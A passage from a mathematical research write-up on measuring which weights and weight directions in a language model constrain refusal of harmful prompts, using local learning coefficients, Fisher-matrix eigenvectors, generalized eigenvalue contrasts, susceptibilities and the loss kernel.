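The quadratic term is the larger one only when $w$ is below 0.01, and at $w=0.01$ the average loss has risen by about $10^{-8}$. At tolerances larger than this, the coefficient is close to ¼, the value it would have without the harmful prompts, and at smaller ones it approaches ½. On harmful prompts alone, it is ½ at every tolerance. With $n\beta=30$, a direction that contributes ¼ to the estimate raises the loss by an average of about 0.008 across the draws, which is nearly a million times too large to reveal the quadratic term.

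For a quadratic landscape, the estimate on average data at inverse temperature $\tau$ is at least as large as the restricted estimate at $p\tau$, with no approximation. Restricting the data therefore works like raising the inverse temperature by a factor of $1/p$ for the harmful prompts alone, without bringing in the weak directions of all other text.

If code is part of the average data and the weights minimize the loss on code and on everything else, the inequality implies that the exact LLC cannot be higher on code than on average text. Wang and colleagues take a higher LLC on code as a sign that an attention head matters more for code. Under these conditions, a measured excess must come from the finite scale or from sampling error. It can still be informative, but it depends on the sampler settings.

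Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of tolerance as an open problem and suggest choosing it to suit the question. For refusal, a natural unit is a rise of 0.69 in the loss summed over a refusal's tokens, which halves the probability of that refusal.

### What counts as the right reply

A set of harmful prompts does not define a loss until each prompt has a target. Three targets are plausible:

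- **A fixed refusal text**, such as a one-sentence apology, used for every prompt. The loss is the negative log-probability of that text.
- **A reference answer**, a safe reply written for the particular prompt. The loss is the negative log-probability of that reply.
- **The model's own predictions** at the trained weights. The loss is the KL divergence from those predictions to the predictions at the new weights.

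Only the third loss, which Ji and colleagues use, has a minimum at the trained weights on any data, so it also guarantees the inequality between the exact LLCs. Bushnaq and colleagues call a loss of this type a behavioral loss. They define it with squared differences between outputs and suggest KL divergence for language models.

When the loss is measured on a fixed text or a reference answer, the trained weights are at a minimum only if no nearby weights make those replies more probable. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, measured how far a Llama-3-8B model was from this condition. They computed the loss on four harmful prompts and its gradient with respect to the output layer's weights only. The last column gives the cosine similarity between each gradient and the gradient for the fixed refusal, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

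| Target | Loss | Gradient norm | Similarity to fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed string | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural response to each prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

A model trained to give that exact refusal would have a much lower loss and gradient. The gradient on four prompts would also not be exactly zero at a minimum of the loss on a larger set. But the differences are large, which suggests that a convenient refusal sentence can be a poor target for a model that usually words its replies differently.

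A slope distorts the estimate in a simple way. Along a direction with slope $g$ and no curvature, the localized posterior is a bell curve centered at $-n\beta g/\gamma$ instead of zero. The average loss falls by $n\beta g^2/\gamma$, so the direction adds

$$-\frac{(n\beta)^2g^2}{\gamma}$$

to the estimate. At $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$ this is $-3g^2$. A slope of 0.41 in one flat direction is enough to cancel a very stiff direction elsewhere. The total can therefore be positive, and look reasonable, while being far too low.

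If the slopes outweigh the curvature, the estimate turns negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this can happen because training need not reach an exact minimum. The loss is a negative log-probability, which cannot fall below zero, so the estimate cannot fall below $-n\beta L_D(\theta^*)$. With $n\beta=30$, this lower limit is about −202 for a loss of 6.74 and −37 for a loss of 1.23. For the KL target, it is zero.

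Discarding bad runs is sensible when the sampler's starting point is known to be critical. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) found that a badly chosen step size could carry the sampler from one critical point to a state with lower loss, so for its table of estimates it dropped every chain in which more than 5 percent of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. With an ill-fitting refusal text, the same rule would remove the chains that moved down the slope and could keep those that had barely moved.

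The choice of target also affects what is measured. The loss on a fixed text measures how tightly the weights are constrained to produce one wording. A change that made the model say "I won't" instead of "I can't" would raise this loss even though the model still refused. A reference answer usually contains facts and advice about its subject, so the result depends partly on the weights that store that knowledge.

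Both losses can also miss changes in behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that two different functions can have the same average loss when that loss is above its minimum. For example, a weight change might make a model refuse more requests about weapons and fewer about drugs, leaving the average loss on refusals unchanged, so the direction of that change would count as flat. The KL target would detect both changes in refusals, but it would also detect a change that only reworded them.

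Wang and colleagues also used another model's predictions as the target. They scored a two-layer transformer by its KL divergence from a one-layer transformer, to measure only the simple patterns that the smaller model could predict. A researcher studying a fine-tuned model could similarly use its predictions from before fine-tuning as the target. The loss would then measure how closely the model matches its original refusals, but the fine-tuned weights would generally not be a minimum of that loss.

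It is possible to keep the guaranteed minimum and ignore most of the wording. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) approximates the probability of refusal by adding up the probabilities of the tokens that most often begin a model's refusals. Call this sum $P_x(\theta)$ for prompt $x$, and let $P_x^*$ be its value at the trained weights. A loss on the decision alone is the average over prompts of

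$$P_x^*\log\frac{P_x^*}{P_x(\theta)}+(1-P_x^*)\log\frac{1-P_x^*}{1-P_x(\theta)}.$$

This is the KL divergence after merging all first tokens into two outcomes, refusal and anything else. Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence, so this loss is never larger than the full KL divergence on the first token. Its exact LLC is no larger either, by the rule behind the earlier inequality. This loss is probably the cleanest of these targets for refusal, provided that the first token indicates whether the model will refuse. The approximation fails if a model often begins refusals and helpful answers with the same word. It is also a poor fit for models that write out their reasoning before they reply.

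### Refusal as a nearly constant output

Refusals are unusually repetitive, which affects both the measurement's target and its result. Zhang and colleagues collected replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful instructions from the same collection. The most common five-word opening began about 1 percent of replies to ordinary instructions and over 20 percent of replies to harmful ones. Half of the Llama model's replies to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

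They also fine-tuned a model on harmful instructions with different kinds of target replies. The model learned to give a fixed refusal almost perfectly within about 100 steps, including on harmful prompts it had not seen. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as fast. When each prompt had its own natural reply, the model never reproduced the targets exactly, as expected when every target is different.

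Zhang and colleagues conclude that a stock refusal is an "outlier mode", a narrow response that a model learns much as it would learn any constant string. If so, stiffness measured with a fixed refusal may reflect a tendency to produce a memorized string when a prompt seems harmful. A comparison of gradients also supports this interpretation. The gradient for the fixed refusal was slightly more similar to the gradient for an unrelated sentence (0.30) than to the gradient for a differently worded refusal (0.23). The difference is small and comes from a single batch of four prompts, but if the target's meaning mattered more than its wording, the two refusals should have been the more similar pair.

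Because refusals are repetitive, most of their tokens also involve no decision. After an apology and "I cannot", the rest is largely predictable. Averaging the loss over tokens therefore dilutes the decision, just as average data dilutes harmful prompts. For example, a direction with $\tau r^2\mu=100$ on the first token and no curvature on later ones adds 0.42 to the estimate when the loss is averaged over a 20-token refusal, but only 0.17 when it is averaged over a 200-token reference answer.

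The later tokens of a refusal also make the loss sensitive to weights that support general language ability. For example, a weight change that damages the model's grammar will lower the probability of any English sentence, including a refusal. Scoring only the first few tokens reduces this problem, as does comparing the result with an estimate on harmless replies of the same length.

### Choosing the prompts

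A harmful prompt is useful here only if the model refuses it. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) used only harmful instructions that its model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, refused. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* removed harmful prompts with an estimated refusal probability below one half, and harmless prompts with an estimated refusal probability above one half.

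A few unsuitable prompts can dominate the result. For example, if the target is a fixed refusal, the model might refuse 90 of 100 harmful prompts with a loss of 0.1 each and answer the other ten with a loss of 7 each. The average loss is then 0.79, and the ten contribute 0.70 of it. Most of the possible decrease in loss, which could make the estimate negative, is therefore on prompts the model doesn't refuse. The KL target would prevent negative values, but the estimate would mix the stiffness of refusals with that of compliant answers.

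The selected prompts, and any LLC computed on them, will also depend on the test used to identify refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) labeled 91,090 replies to harmful prompts in two ways, by checking for refusal phrases in a fluent reply and by using Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. The labels differed for 9,653 replies, or about 11 percent. *Beyond a Single Direction* found phrase matching less reliable for reasoning models.

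Filtering can also make the weights behind refusal look sloppy if it leaves only prompts the model refuses confidently, even though a large enough change to those weights would stop the model from refusing. Suppose a weight change shifts the log-odds of refusal by $z$. The curvature of the two-outcome KL loss with respect to $z$ is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability of refusal. This is 0.25 for a prompt the model refuses half the time and 0.001 for one it refuses 99.9 percent of the time. If the weights affect the log-odds equally on both prompts, the curvature is 250 times higher for the first.

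The quadratic approximation is also poor for such prompts. Lowering the refusal probability from 99.9 to 50 percent raises the true KL loss by 0.69, but the curvature at the starting point predicts an increase of only 0.024. An LLC estimate would capture this difference if its samples reached that far, but the Fisher matrix at the trained weights would not. Reporting results separately for prompts with different refusal probabilities would show how much of a result comes from a few borderline cases.

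The number of prompts also limits how large the LLC can be. Ji and colleagues prove that if the matrix of first derivatives of a model's log-odds has constant rank near the trained weights, the exact LLC for the KL loss is half that rank. With one refusal decision per prompt, 100 prompts give a rank of at most 100, so the LLC cannot exceed 50 under this condition. A low value may therefore mean only that the dataset is small. Adding prompts would help to check this, because the estimate should level off if refusal on different prompts depends on the same few directions and keep growing if each prompt adds its own constraint.

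Harmful prompts also differ from average text in ways that have nothing to do with harm. They are usually short instructions in a chat format, and many concern chemistry, computer security or weapons. Subject matter alone can change an LLC. In a two-layer transformer with about three million weights, Wang and colleagues found that estimates on paper abstracts were higher for mathematics than for computer science, followed by physics and then economics. For most of their datasets, the LLC curve over training looked like the curve for average text, shifted up or down.

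A difference between harmful prompts and web text is weak evidence about refusal, because the two also differ in format and subject. Harmless instructions from a general collection match harmful prompts in format but not in subject. A better comparison would use harmless questions on the same subjects, such as how to store a dangerous chemical safely, along with several rewordings of each harmful request. Even then, the results may not hold for a new set of prompts, since the weights a method locates can change with the prompts used.

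*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes a method that does not require choosing a dataset in advance. It searches for weight directions that can be removed on some inputs without affecting the output, which reveals groups of inputs. To use the data-restricted LLC, the researcher must first find the right group. If a model handles requests about weapons and requests about fraud with different weights, measuring the LLC on a single dataset of harmful prompts will not separate the two sets of weights.

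Even with matched prompts, the LLC is a single total that doesn't show which weights the loss depends on. Suppose the loss on harmful prompts rises by $u^2$ and the loss on matched harmless prompts rises by $v^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are changes in two different weights. Both datasets then have an LLC of ½, even though they constrain different weights.

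## From a single number to components and weight directions

An LLC computed over all the weights can't show which directions are stiff, because rotating weight space moves those directions but leaves the exact LLC unchanged. Locating the constraints requires either varying only some of the weights or computing the stiff directions directly.

### Varying one component at a time

Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer usually contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. To measure how tightly data constrain one such component, Wang and colleagues vary its weights $\theta_C$ and hold all the others at their trained values $\theta^*_{\text{rest}}$. Let $V_{C,D}(t)$ be the volume of the settings of $\theta_C$ near $\theta_C^*$ for which

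$$L_D(\theta_C,\theta^*_{\text{rest}})-L_D(\theta^*)<t.$$

Putting this volume in place of $V_D(t)$ in the definition of the data-restricted LLC gives the component-restricted LLC, which they call the weight-refined LLC.

This restricts the weights, and it also restricts the data if $D$ is a set of harmful prompts rather than average data.

The estimator stays almost the same, but the sampler updates only the component's own weights at each SGLD step. Wang and colleagues used $\gamma=200$ and four chains of 200 steps. A head with a high estimate on harmful prompts and a low one on matched harmless prompts would be a candidate for a role in refusal.

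Comparisons between different kinds of component are harder to interpret, partly because the components differ in size. In Pythia-1B, an attention head has about 2.1 million weights and a feed-forward block about 33.6 million, so the block has more directions that data could constrain. The exact LLC also does not measure how much a component affects the output. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output with mean $s\theta$ and fixed noise. Its LLC is ½ for any positive $s$, but the effect of setting $\theta$ to zero grows as $s^2$.

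The LLCs of separate components do not always add up to their joint LLC. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, with $u$ in one head and $v$ in another, each head has an LLC of ½, and the two heads together also have an LLC of ½. Ji and colleagues prove that for a quadratic loss the joint estimate is never larger than the sum of the separate ones, and that it equals the sum if the loss has no cross terms between components.

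Redundant components can cause the opposite problem. Ji and colleagues consider the output $a+b-ab$ at $a=b=1$. The output stays at 1 if either number is set to 0, but falls to 0 if both are. With $u=a-1$ and $v=b-1$, the squared change in output is $u^2v^2$. Varying $u$ or $v$ alone never changes the output, so each has an LLC of 0, but together they have an LLC of ½. If either of two heads could produce a refusal without the other, measuring one head at a time could miss both. Checking every pair of Pythia-1B's 144 components would take 10,296 measurements and could still miss larger redundant groups.

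### Stiff directions from the Fisher matrix

Even a single attention head has millions of weights, so a component-restricted LLC locates the sensitive weights only roughly. Springer and colleagues define the sensitive part of weight space more precisely, as the span of the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix on safety data.

These eigenvectors are closely related to the directions that contribute to the LLC. When the exact LLC is half the rank of the Fisher matrix, as under Ji and colleagues' constant-rank condition, the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span all the constrained directions. In general, half the rank of the Hessian is only a lower bound on the LLC, as Wang and colleagues note, because the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues don't cover directions in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the distance moved.

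For a model with eight billion weights, the Fisher matrix has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. The Lanczos method finds its leading eigenvectors using only products of the matrix with individual vectors:

1. Choose a random direction $q_1$ of length one.
2. Compute $Fq_1$, subtract the part that lies along $q_1$, and rescale the rest to length one. This gives $q_2$.
3. Repeat with the newest direction, subtracting the parts along all earlier ones, until there are $m$ directions.
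4. Form the small $m\times m$ matrix $T$ with entries $q_i^{\top}Fq_j$ and compute its eigenvectors.

If $c$ is a leading eigenvector of $T$, then $c_1q_1+\dots+c_mq_m$ approximates a leading eigenvector of $F$. The method works because multiplying by $F$ stretches a vector most along the stiffest directions. With eigenvalues of 100 and 1, three multiplications scale the stiff component by a factor of a million and leave the other unchanged.

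Each product takes a small multiple of the compute needed for a gradient. For the KL loss, whose Hessian at the trained weights is the Fisher matrix, ordinary Hessian-vector products are enough. Ji and colleagues ran 32 Lanczos steps from each of four random starting vectors for every component of Pythia-1B, or about 18,000 products per checkpoint. Because they wanted the eigenvalues, they didn't need to keep the long vectors afterwards. To recover directions for all eight billion weights of a larger model, a researcher would have to store each $q_i$. At four bytes per weight, each vector takes 32 gigabytes, so 32 of them take about a terabyte.

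With few prompts there is a shortcut. Guo and colleagues compute their empirical Fisher matrix separately for each weight matrix, from 100 harmful prompts. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the $i$-th refusal, then

$$\hat F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i g_i^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank at most $N$, and each eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is a linear combination of the $N$ gradients. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the $N\times N$ matrix with entries $g_i\cdot g_j/N$. For 100 prompts, the calculation reduces to a 100-by-100 matrix.

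Springer and colleagues instead compress the gradients of each weight matrix to 4,096 random combinations and compute the Fisher matrix in that compressed space. They compress a fine-tuning update in the same way and use the curvature along the compressed update to predict how much the update will harm safety. The compression introduces an error of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, in the cosine similarity between an update and a gradient, so a true similarity of 0.001 would be too small to detect. They suggest this error as one reason their score failed to flag a harmful fine-tuning dataset.

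Individual eigenvectors can also be unstable when their eigenvalues are close. Suppose two directions have true curvatures of 1.00 and 0.99, and sampling error adds a cross term of 0.01. The leading eigenvector then rotates by about 32 degrees. If the second curvature is 0.50, the same error rotates it by about one degree. Wang and colleagues often saw no clear gap between large and small eigenvalues, so they set their cutoff arbitrarily. Without a gap, which directions count as leading depends on both the cutoff and the sample of prompts.

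The choice of data can matter just as much. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with wrong labels on 10 percent of the images, which the network could learn only by memorizing them. They then kept only the part of each layer's weights along the leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix. When they computed that matrix on correctly labeled images, the network still classified images well but began to lose the wrong labels it had memorized. Computing it on the full mixture gave leading eigenvectors that combined classification with memorization, although some individual layers still separated the two. This supports computing the eigenvectors on harmful prompts alone, but the networks were small and the experiments did not test refusal.

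Even then, averaging over harmful prompts favors whatever they and their replies have in common, which includes English grammar as well as refusal.

### Removing directions that matter for all text

To separate refusal from grammar, we can look for directions with high curvature on harmful prompts relative to their curvature on other text. Let $F_H$ be the Fisher matrix on harmful prompts and $F_R$ the one on average data with all harmful prompts removed. Matched harmless prompts could replace the average data. The contrast is the ratio

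$$\rho(d)=\frac{d^{\top}F_H\,d}{d^{\top}(F_R+\epsilon I)\,d},$$

where $d$ is a direction, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Lengthening $d$ does not change the ratio, so we can fix the denominator at 1 and maximize the numerator. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$F_H\,d=\rho\,(F_R+\epsilon I)\,d.$$

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem. Its largest eigenvalue is the highest achievable ratio, and its leading eigenvector is the direction that achieves it.

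The constant keeps the denominator above zero. *Stochastic Zeroth-Order Method for Computing Generalized Rayleigh Quotients* (2025) defines such ratios only for a denominator matrix with positive curvature in every direction, which $F_R$ usually lacks. Without the constant, a direction with almost no effect on harmful prompts and none at all on other text would have an infinite ratio. Three invented directions illustrate how its size matters:

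| Direction | Curvature on harmful prompts | Curvature on other text | Ratio at $\epsilon=10^{-6}$ | Ratio at $\epsilon=1$ | Ratio at $\epsilon=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.091 |
| Refusal | 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 9.1 | 0.010 |
| Almost unused | 0.001 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

If the constant is too small, the almost unused direction ranks first. If it is too large, the denominator is nearly the same for every direction, so the grammar direction ranks first, as it does among the eigenvectors of $F_H$. A natural choice for the constant is the threshold curvature $\gamma/n\beta$ of an LLC estimate on the same data.

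The constant also makes the result depend on the units of the weights, because $\epsilon I$ treats a unit change in every weight alike. Ji and colleagues measure each weight relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix, which would be a reasonable convention here.

Sampling error is a more serious problem. An empirical Fisher matrix from 1,000 harmless texts has rank at most 1,000, so its estimated curvature is zero across nearly all dimensions of an eight-billion-dimensional space. Maximizing the ratio tends to pick directions that are flat on those 1,000 texts by chance. A researcher would need to remeasure the curvature along the chosen directions on new harmless text and discard those with high curvature.

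Researchers have used similar contrasts on activations, the intermediate values that a network computes from its input. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (2026) looks for fine-tuning directions that help most with a new task for a given risk of forgetting old ones. It measures benefit and risk with two matrices, computed from activations on new-task and old-task data. The method uses generalized eigenvectors because the eigenvectors of either matrix alone separate only one of the two quantities into independent parts. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) contrasts the activations for one target behavior with those for other targets, and adds 0.01 times the identity matrix to the denominator. These methods are precedents for the mathematics but not evidence about where refusal is stored, because a direction in activation space is not a change to the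 weights.

### Counting shared directions

The LLC cannot identify these directions, but comparing three LLCs can show how many the two datasets share. Suppose both losses are quadratic and minimized at the trained weights. Let $S_H$ be the space of directions that harmful prompts constrain and $S_R$ the space that the other data constrain. Each dataset's LLC is then half the dimension of its space.

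A mixture of the datasets has the loss $pL_H+(1-p)L_R$, with $p$ between 0 and 1. Neither loss has negative curvature, so the curvatures cannot cancel, and a direction is flat for the mixture only if it is flat for both datasets. The directions that the mixture constrains therefore span $S_H+S_R$. Its dimension is the sum of the two dimensions minus the dimension of the part they share, which gives

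$$\lambda_H+\lambda_R-\lambda_{\text{mix}}=\tfrac12\dim(S_H\cap S_R).$$

For example, let the curvature matrices be diagonal, with entries $(1,1,0)$ for harmful prompts and $(0,1,1)$ for the other data. Each dataset constrains two directions and has an LLC of 1. An equal mixture has entries $(½,1,½)$, so it constrains all three directions and has an LLC of 3/2. The identity gives $1+1-\tfrac32=\tfrac12$, which corresponds to the second direction, the only one that both datasets constrain.

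For refusal, the more useful quantity is $\lambda_{\text{mix}}-\lambda_R$, which is half the number of directions that harmful prompts add. Here it is also ½, from the first direction. The comparison data must not contain harmful prompts with the same targets. If it does, it already imposes every harmful-prompt constraint, and the exact identity will count all of those constraints as shared.

The exact identity is also too strict for real networks. If each dataset constrains a single direction and the two directions are one degree apart, the mixture constrains two directions, so the identity gives zero overlap. Estimates at a finite scale can treat such directions as nearly the same. For a fair comparison, we can mix the datasets equally and double $n\beta$ for the mixture, so that each dataset has as much influence as it had alone. The quadratic formula then gives an overlap of 0.49 for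 two directions one degree apart when each has $\tau r^2\mu=100$ on its own dataset, close to the ½ for a shared direction. At $\tau r^2\mu=10^6$, the overlap is only 0.003.

For losses that are not quadratic, the difference may not count directions. If moving $w$ raises the harmful-prompt loss by $w^4$ and the other loss by $w^2$, the LLCs are ¼ for the harmful-prompt loss, ½ for the other loss and ½ for the two combined. The difference is ¼, which would mean half a shared direction.

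### Small differences between large numbers

The overlap test requires three LLC estimates with comparable settings. For a model with billions of weights, each SGLD estimate takes a hundred or more gradient steps through the whole model. This uses little compute compared with training, but reaching the precision the test requires can take much more.

Suppose the estimates are 300 for harmful prompts, 500 for other data and 790 for the mixture. Their difference is 10, or 20 shared directions in the ideal case. Ji and colleagues' Lanczos estimates, at their largest reported scale for the final checkpoint, typically varied by about 1.4 percent between random starting vectors. If all three estimates had independent errors of that size, the error in the difference would be

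$$0.014\sqrt{300^2+500^2+790^2}\approx14,$$

which is larger than the difference itself. Averaging four starting vectors would reduce the error to about 7. Reducing it to 1 would take about 190 starting vectors per estimate, and at 32 steps each that is about 6,000 matrix-vector products. Using the same starting vectors for all three estimates should cancel some of the error, but it would not remove the error from using a limited set of prompts. SGLD estimates have further errors from the step size and from chains that have not settled, and these need not cancel.

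Comparing eigenvectors directly avoids the subtraction. The researcher takes the leading eigenvectors from each dataset, computes the dot product of each one from the first dataset with each one from the second, and adds up the squares. In the three-direction example, this gives 1, the correct number of shared directions. But for a large model, the researcher has to store the eigenvectors and decide how many to keep. If the spectrum has no gap, the result can depend heavily on that decision.

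## Harmful-prompt loss under weight changes that ordinary data permit

A researcher can sample weight settings from the localized posterior of average data and compute the loss on harmful prompts at each one. If that loss rises a lot, the model's replies to harmful prompts vary along directions that average data constrain only weakly. This is an alternative to measuring the stiff directions of each dataset separately and comparing them.

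### The mean rise in harmful-prompt loss

Let $p_A$ be the localized posterior of average data $A$, and let $L_H$ be the loss on harmful prompts. The cross-distribution loss rise is

$$R=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p_A}[L_H(\theta)]-L_H(\theta^*).$$

Gradients from $L_H$ steer the sampler for the data-restricted LLC away from changes that damage refusal, but this sampler does not use them. If average data do not limit such changes, only the pull toward $\theta^*$ does.

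Suppose both losses are KL divergences from the trained model's own predictions and are close to quadratic, with Fisher matrices $F_A$ and $F_H$. The draws then form a bell curve around $\theta^*$ with covariance $\Sigma=(n\beta F_A+\gamma I)^{-1}$. A displacement $\Delta$ raises the harmful-prompt loss by $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F_H\Delta$, and averaging over the draws gives

$$R=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(F_H\Sigma),$$

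where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

For example, let the average loss rise by $100u^2+0.01v^2$ and the harmful-prompt loss by $100u^2+100v^2$. The first direction could be grammar, which matters for all text, and the second could be refusal. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, the two measurements come out as follows:

| Direction | Variance of the draws under $p_A$ | Contribution to $R$ | Contribution to the LLC estimate on harmful prompts |
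|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ (grammar) | 0.00016 | 0.016 | 0.476 |
| $v$ (refusal) | 0.0033 | 0.333 | 0.476 |

The two directions contribute equally to the LLC estimate because harmful prompts constrain them equally. The cross-distribution rise is 21 times as large along $v$ as along the other direction, because average data let the draws move freely along $v$. Multiplying the rise along $v$ by $n\beta$, as in an LLC estimate, gives a contribution of 10, far above the LLC limit of ½ per direction.

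This measurement is closely related to the contrast between Fisher matrices. If $\rho_i$ are the generalized eigenvalues of $F_H$ against $F_A+\epsilon I$, with $\epsilon=\gamma/n\beta$, then

$$R=\frac{1}{2n\beta}\sum_i\rho_i.$$

The mean rise is therefore the sum of the ratios that the eigenvalue problem ranks. Estimating it requires only the harmful-prompt loss at each draw, not large matrices or stored eigenvectors.

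A few directions or very many can produce the same sum. Five directions like $v$ give a rise of about 1.7, and so do a billion directions that average data don't constrain at all, each with a harmful-prompt curvature of only 0.000001. We can distinguish the two cases by the spread across draws. For $k$ equal directions in a quadratic landscape, the variance of the rise is $2R^2/k$, so its standard deviation is about 1.1 with five directions and less than 0.0001 with a billion.

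A second problem is that the sampled weight changes may raise the loss on ordinary data too much. At the published Pythia settings, an LLC estimate of 100 means that the sampled models' average loss is 3.3 higher than the trained model's. A model damaged that badly would fail at everything, including refusing. In the two-direction example, the average loss rises by only 0.016 while the harmful-prompt loss rises by 0.35, and a contrast of this kind would be informative. A researcher would need to report both increases, along with the increase on matched harmless prompts. Generating replies with the sampled weights would also show whether the model had stopped refusing or had only reworded its refusals.

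### Susceptibilities

The same draws can also show how the harmful-prompt loss would respond to a slightly different data mix. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) introduced susceptibilities for language models to measure this kind of response. The term comes from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly a material magnetizes in an external field.

Let $\phi(\theta)$ be an observable, meaning any number that depends on the weights, such as $L_H(\theta)$. Replacing a fraction $h$ of the average data with data from $D$ changes the loss from $L_A$ to $L_A+h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L=L_D-L_A$. Write $\pi(\theta)$ for the localization term $e^{-\gamma\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2/2}$. The posterior average of the observable is

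$$\langle\phi\rangle_h=\frac{\int\phi\,e^{-n\beta(L_A+h\Delta L)}\,\pi\,d\theta}{\int e^{-n\beta(L_A+h\Delta L)}\,\pi\,d\theta}.$$

Differentiating either integral with respect to $h$ brings down a factor of $-n\beta\,\Delta L$. At $h=0$ the quotient rule then gives

$$\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle_h}{dh}=-n\beta\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big).$$

The bracket is the covariance of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ over the original draws. The susceptibility is this derivative divided by $n\beta$:

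$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\Delta L).$$

Adding data from $D$ makes draws with a high $\Delta L$ less likely. If those draws also tend to have a high $\phi$, the average of $\phi$ falls. The calculation requires no retraining or new sampling.

In the two-direction example, when the observable and the added data are both harmful prompts, $\Delta L=99.99v^2$, and $u$ drops out because both datasets constrain it equally. The susceptibility is about −0.22, and the derivative is 30 times that, or −6.6. Moving 1 percent of the mix to harmful prompts should therefore lower the mean harmful-prompt loss by 0.066, and an exact calculation gives 0.055. Susceptibilities are reliable only for small changes to the data. For a 10 percent shift, the linear prediction is a fall of 0.66, more than the whole rise of 0.35, and the true fall is 0.22.

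The sampler can use data other than the model's training data. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) also sampled from posteriors for other distributions, and their observable was always the loss on some dataset. One of their models, a transformer with 15 million weights, learned to generate grids in which a connected path of occupied sites runs from bottom to top. Its susceptibilities suggested that this rule would be easier to learn from sparser grids, and models retrained on more of them did learn it faster. For refusal, we could sample from the posterior of a harmless fine-tuning dataset. The cross-distribution rise would measure how much refusal varies among nearby weight settings that suit the new task.

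### Which components respond

Baker and colleagues used a different observable, the rise in average loss when only one component's weights vary. The posterior average of this observable is closely related to the component-restricted LLC, so its susceptibility roughly measures how fast that LLC changes as the data mix shifts. A susceptibility can be computed for a single next token in its context, and a dataset's susceptibility is the average over its tokens.

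Baker and colleagues subtract each component's average susceptibility, then infer the component's role from the sign of the result. The value is negative if weight changes that make a token less likely also tend to raise the average loss, which they take to mean that the component supports that token. A positive value suggests that the component suppresses it. An attention head that supports refusals should therefore have negative values on refusal tokens after harmful prompts.

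They tested the method on a two-layer transformer with three million weights and 16 attention heads. The strongest pattern in the token values separated the beginnings of words from their ends, and it accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance in each layer. The second accounted for less than 2 percent, but it identified the heads of the model's induction circuit, which continues a sequence by copying what followed the same text earlier. This happened in all four training runs they examined. A pattern for refusal could account for an equally small share of the variance.

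The heads' susceptibilities barely correlated with the change in loss from ablating each head (removing its output). The researchers took this as a sign that susceptibilities carry information that ablation doesn't provide. A large susceptibility on refusals therefore would not show that removing the head stops the model from refusing.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, computing the susceptibility of 780,000 tokens in context, drawn from 13 kinds of text, for every attention head. Tokens with similar values across the heads formed 510 clusters, most of which were easy to interpret. An opening parenthesis belonged to one cluster when it began a function's arguments and to another when it labeled a multiple-choice answer. Modal verbs such as "will" and "must" shared a cluster.

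Gordon and colleagues compared these clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8 percent) matched a feature. They warn against reading much into this rate because the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, and because a token can have several features but only one cluster. The clusters stayed together when they recomputed the susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Clustering the larger models' susceptibilities directly gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, which may be because larger models are harder to sample or respond in more complex ways.

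These results make it plausible that refusals would form a recognizable group, but the experiments could not test this because Pythia models have no refusal training. Most of the clusters also reflect grammar, formatting or code, so a cluster of refusals might reflect only their stock wording rather than the decision to refuse.

### The loss kernel

Taking losses on two individual inputs gives a simpler covariance. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, define it for inputs $z$ and $z'$ as

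$$K(z,z')=\mathrm{Cov}_{\theta\sim p_A}\big[\ell_z(\theta),\ell_{z'}(\theta)\big].$$

A large positive value means that the same permitted weight changes raise both losses. Applying the kernel to refusal could show whether refusals of requests about weapons and requests about fraud depend on the same weights.

For small displacements, each loss changes by $g_z^{\top}\Delta$, where $g_z$ is its gradient at the trained weights. The kernel is then approximately

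$$K(z,z')\approx g_z^{\top}\,(n\beta H_A+\gamma I)^{-1}g_{z'},$$

where $H_A$ is the Hessian on average data. With its sign reversed, this is a damped influence function, a standard estimate of how giving one training example more weight would change the loss on another. Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives more weight to directions that average data leave loose.

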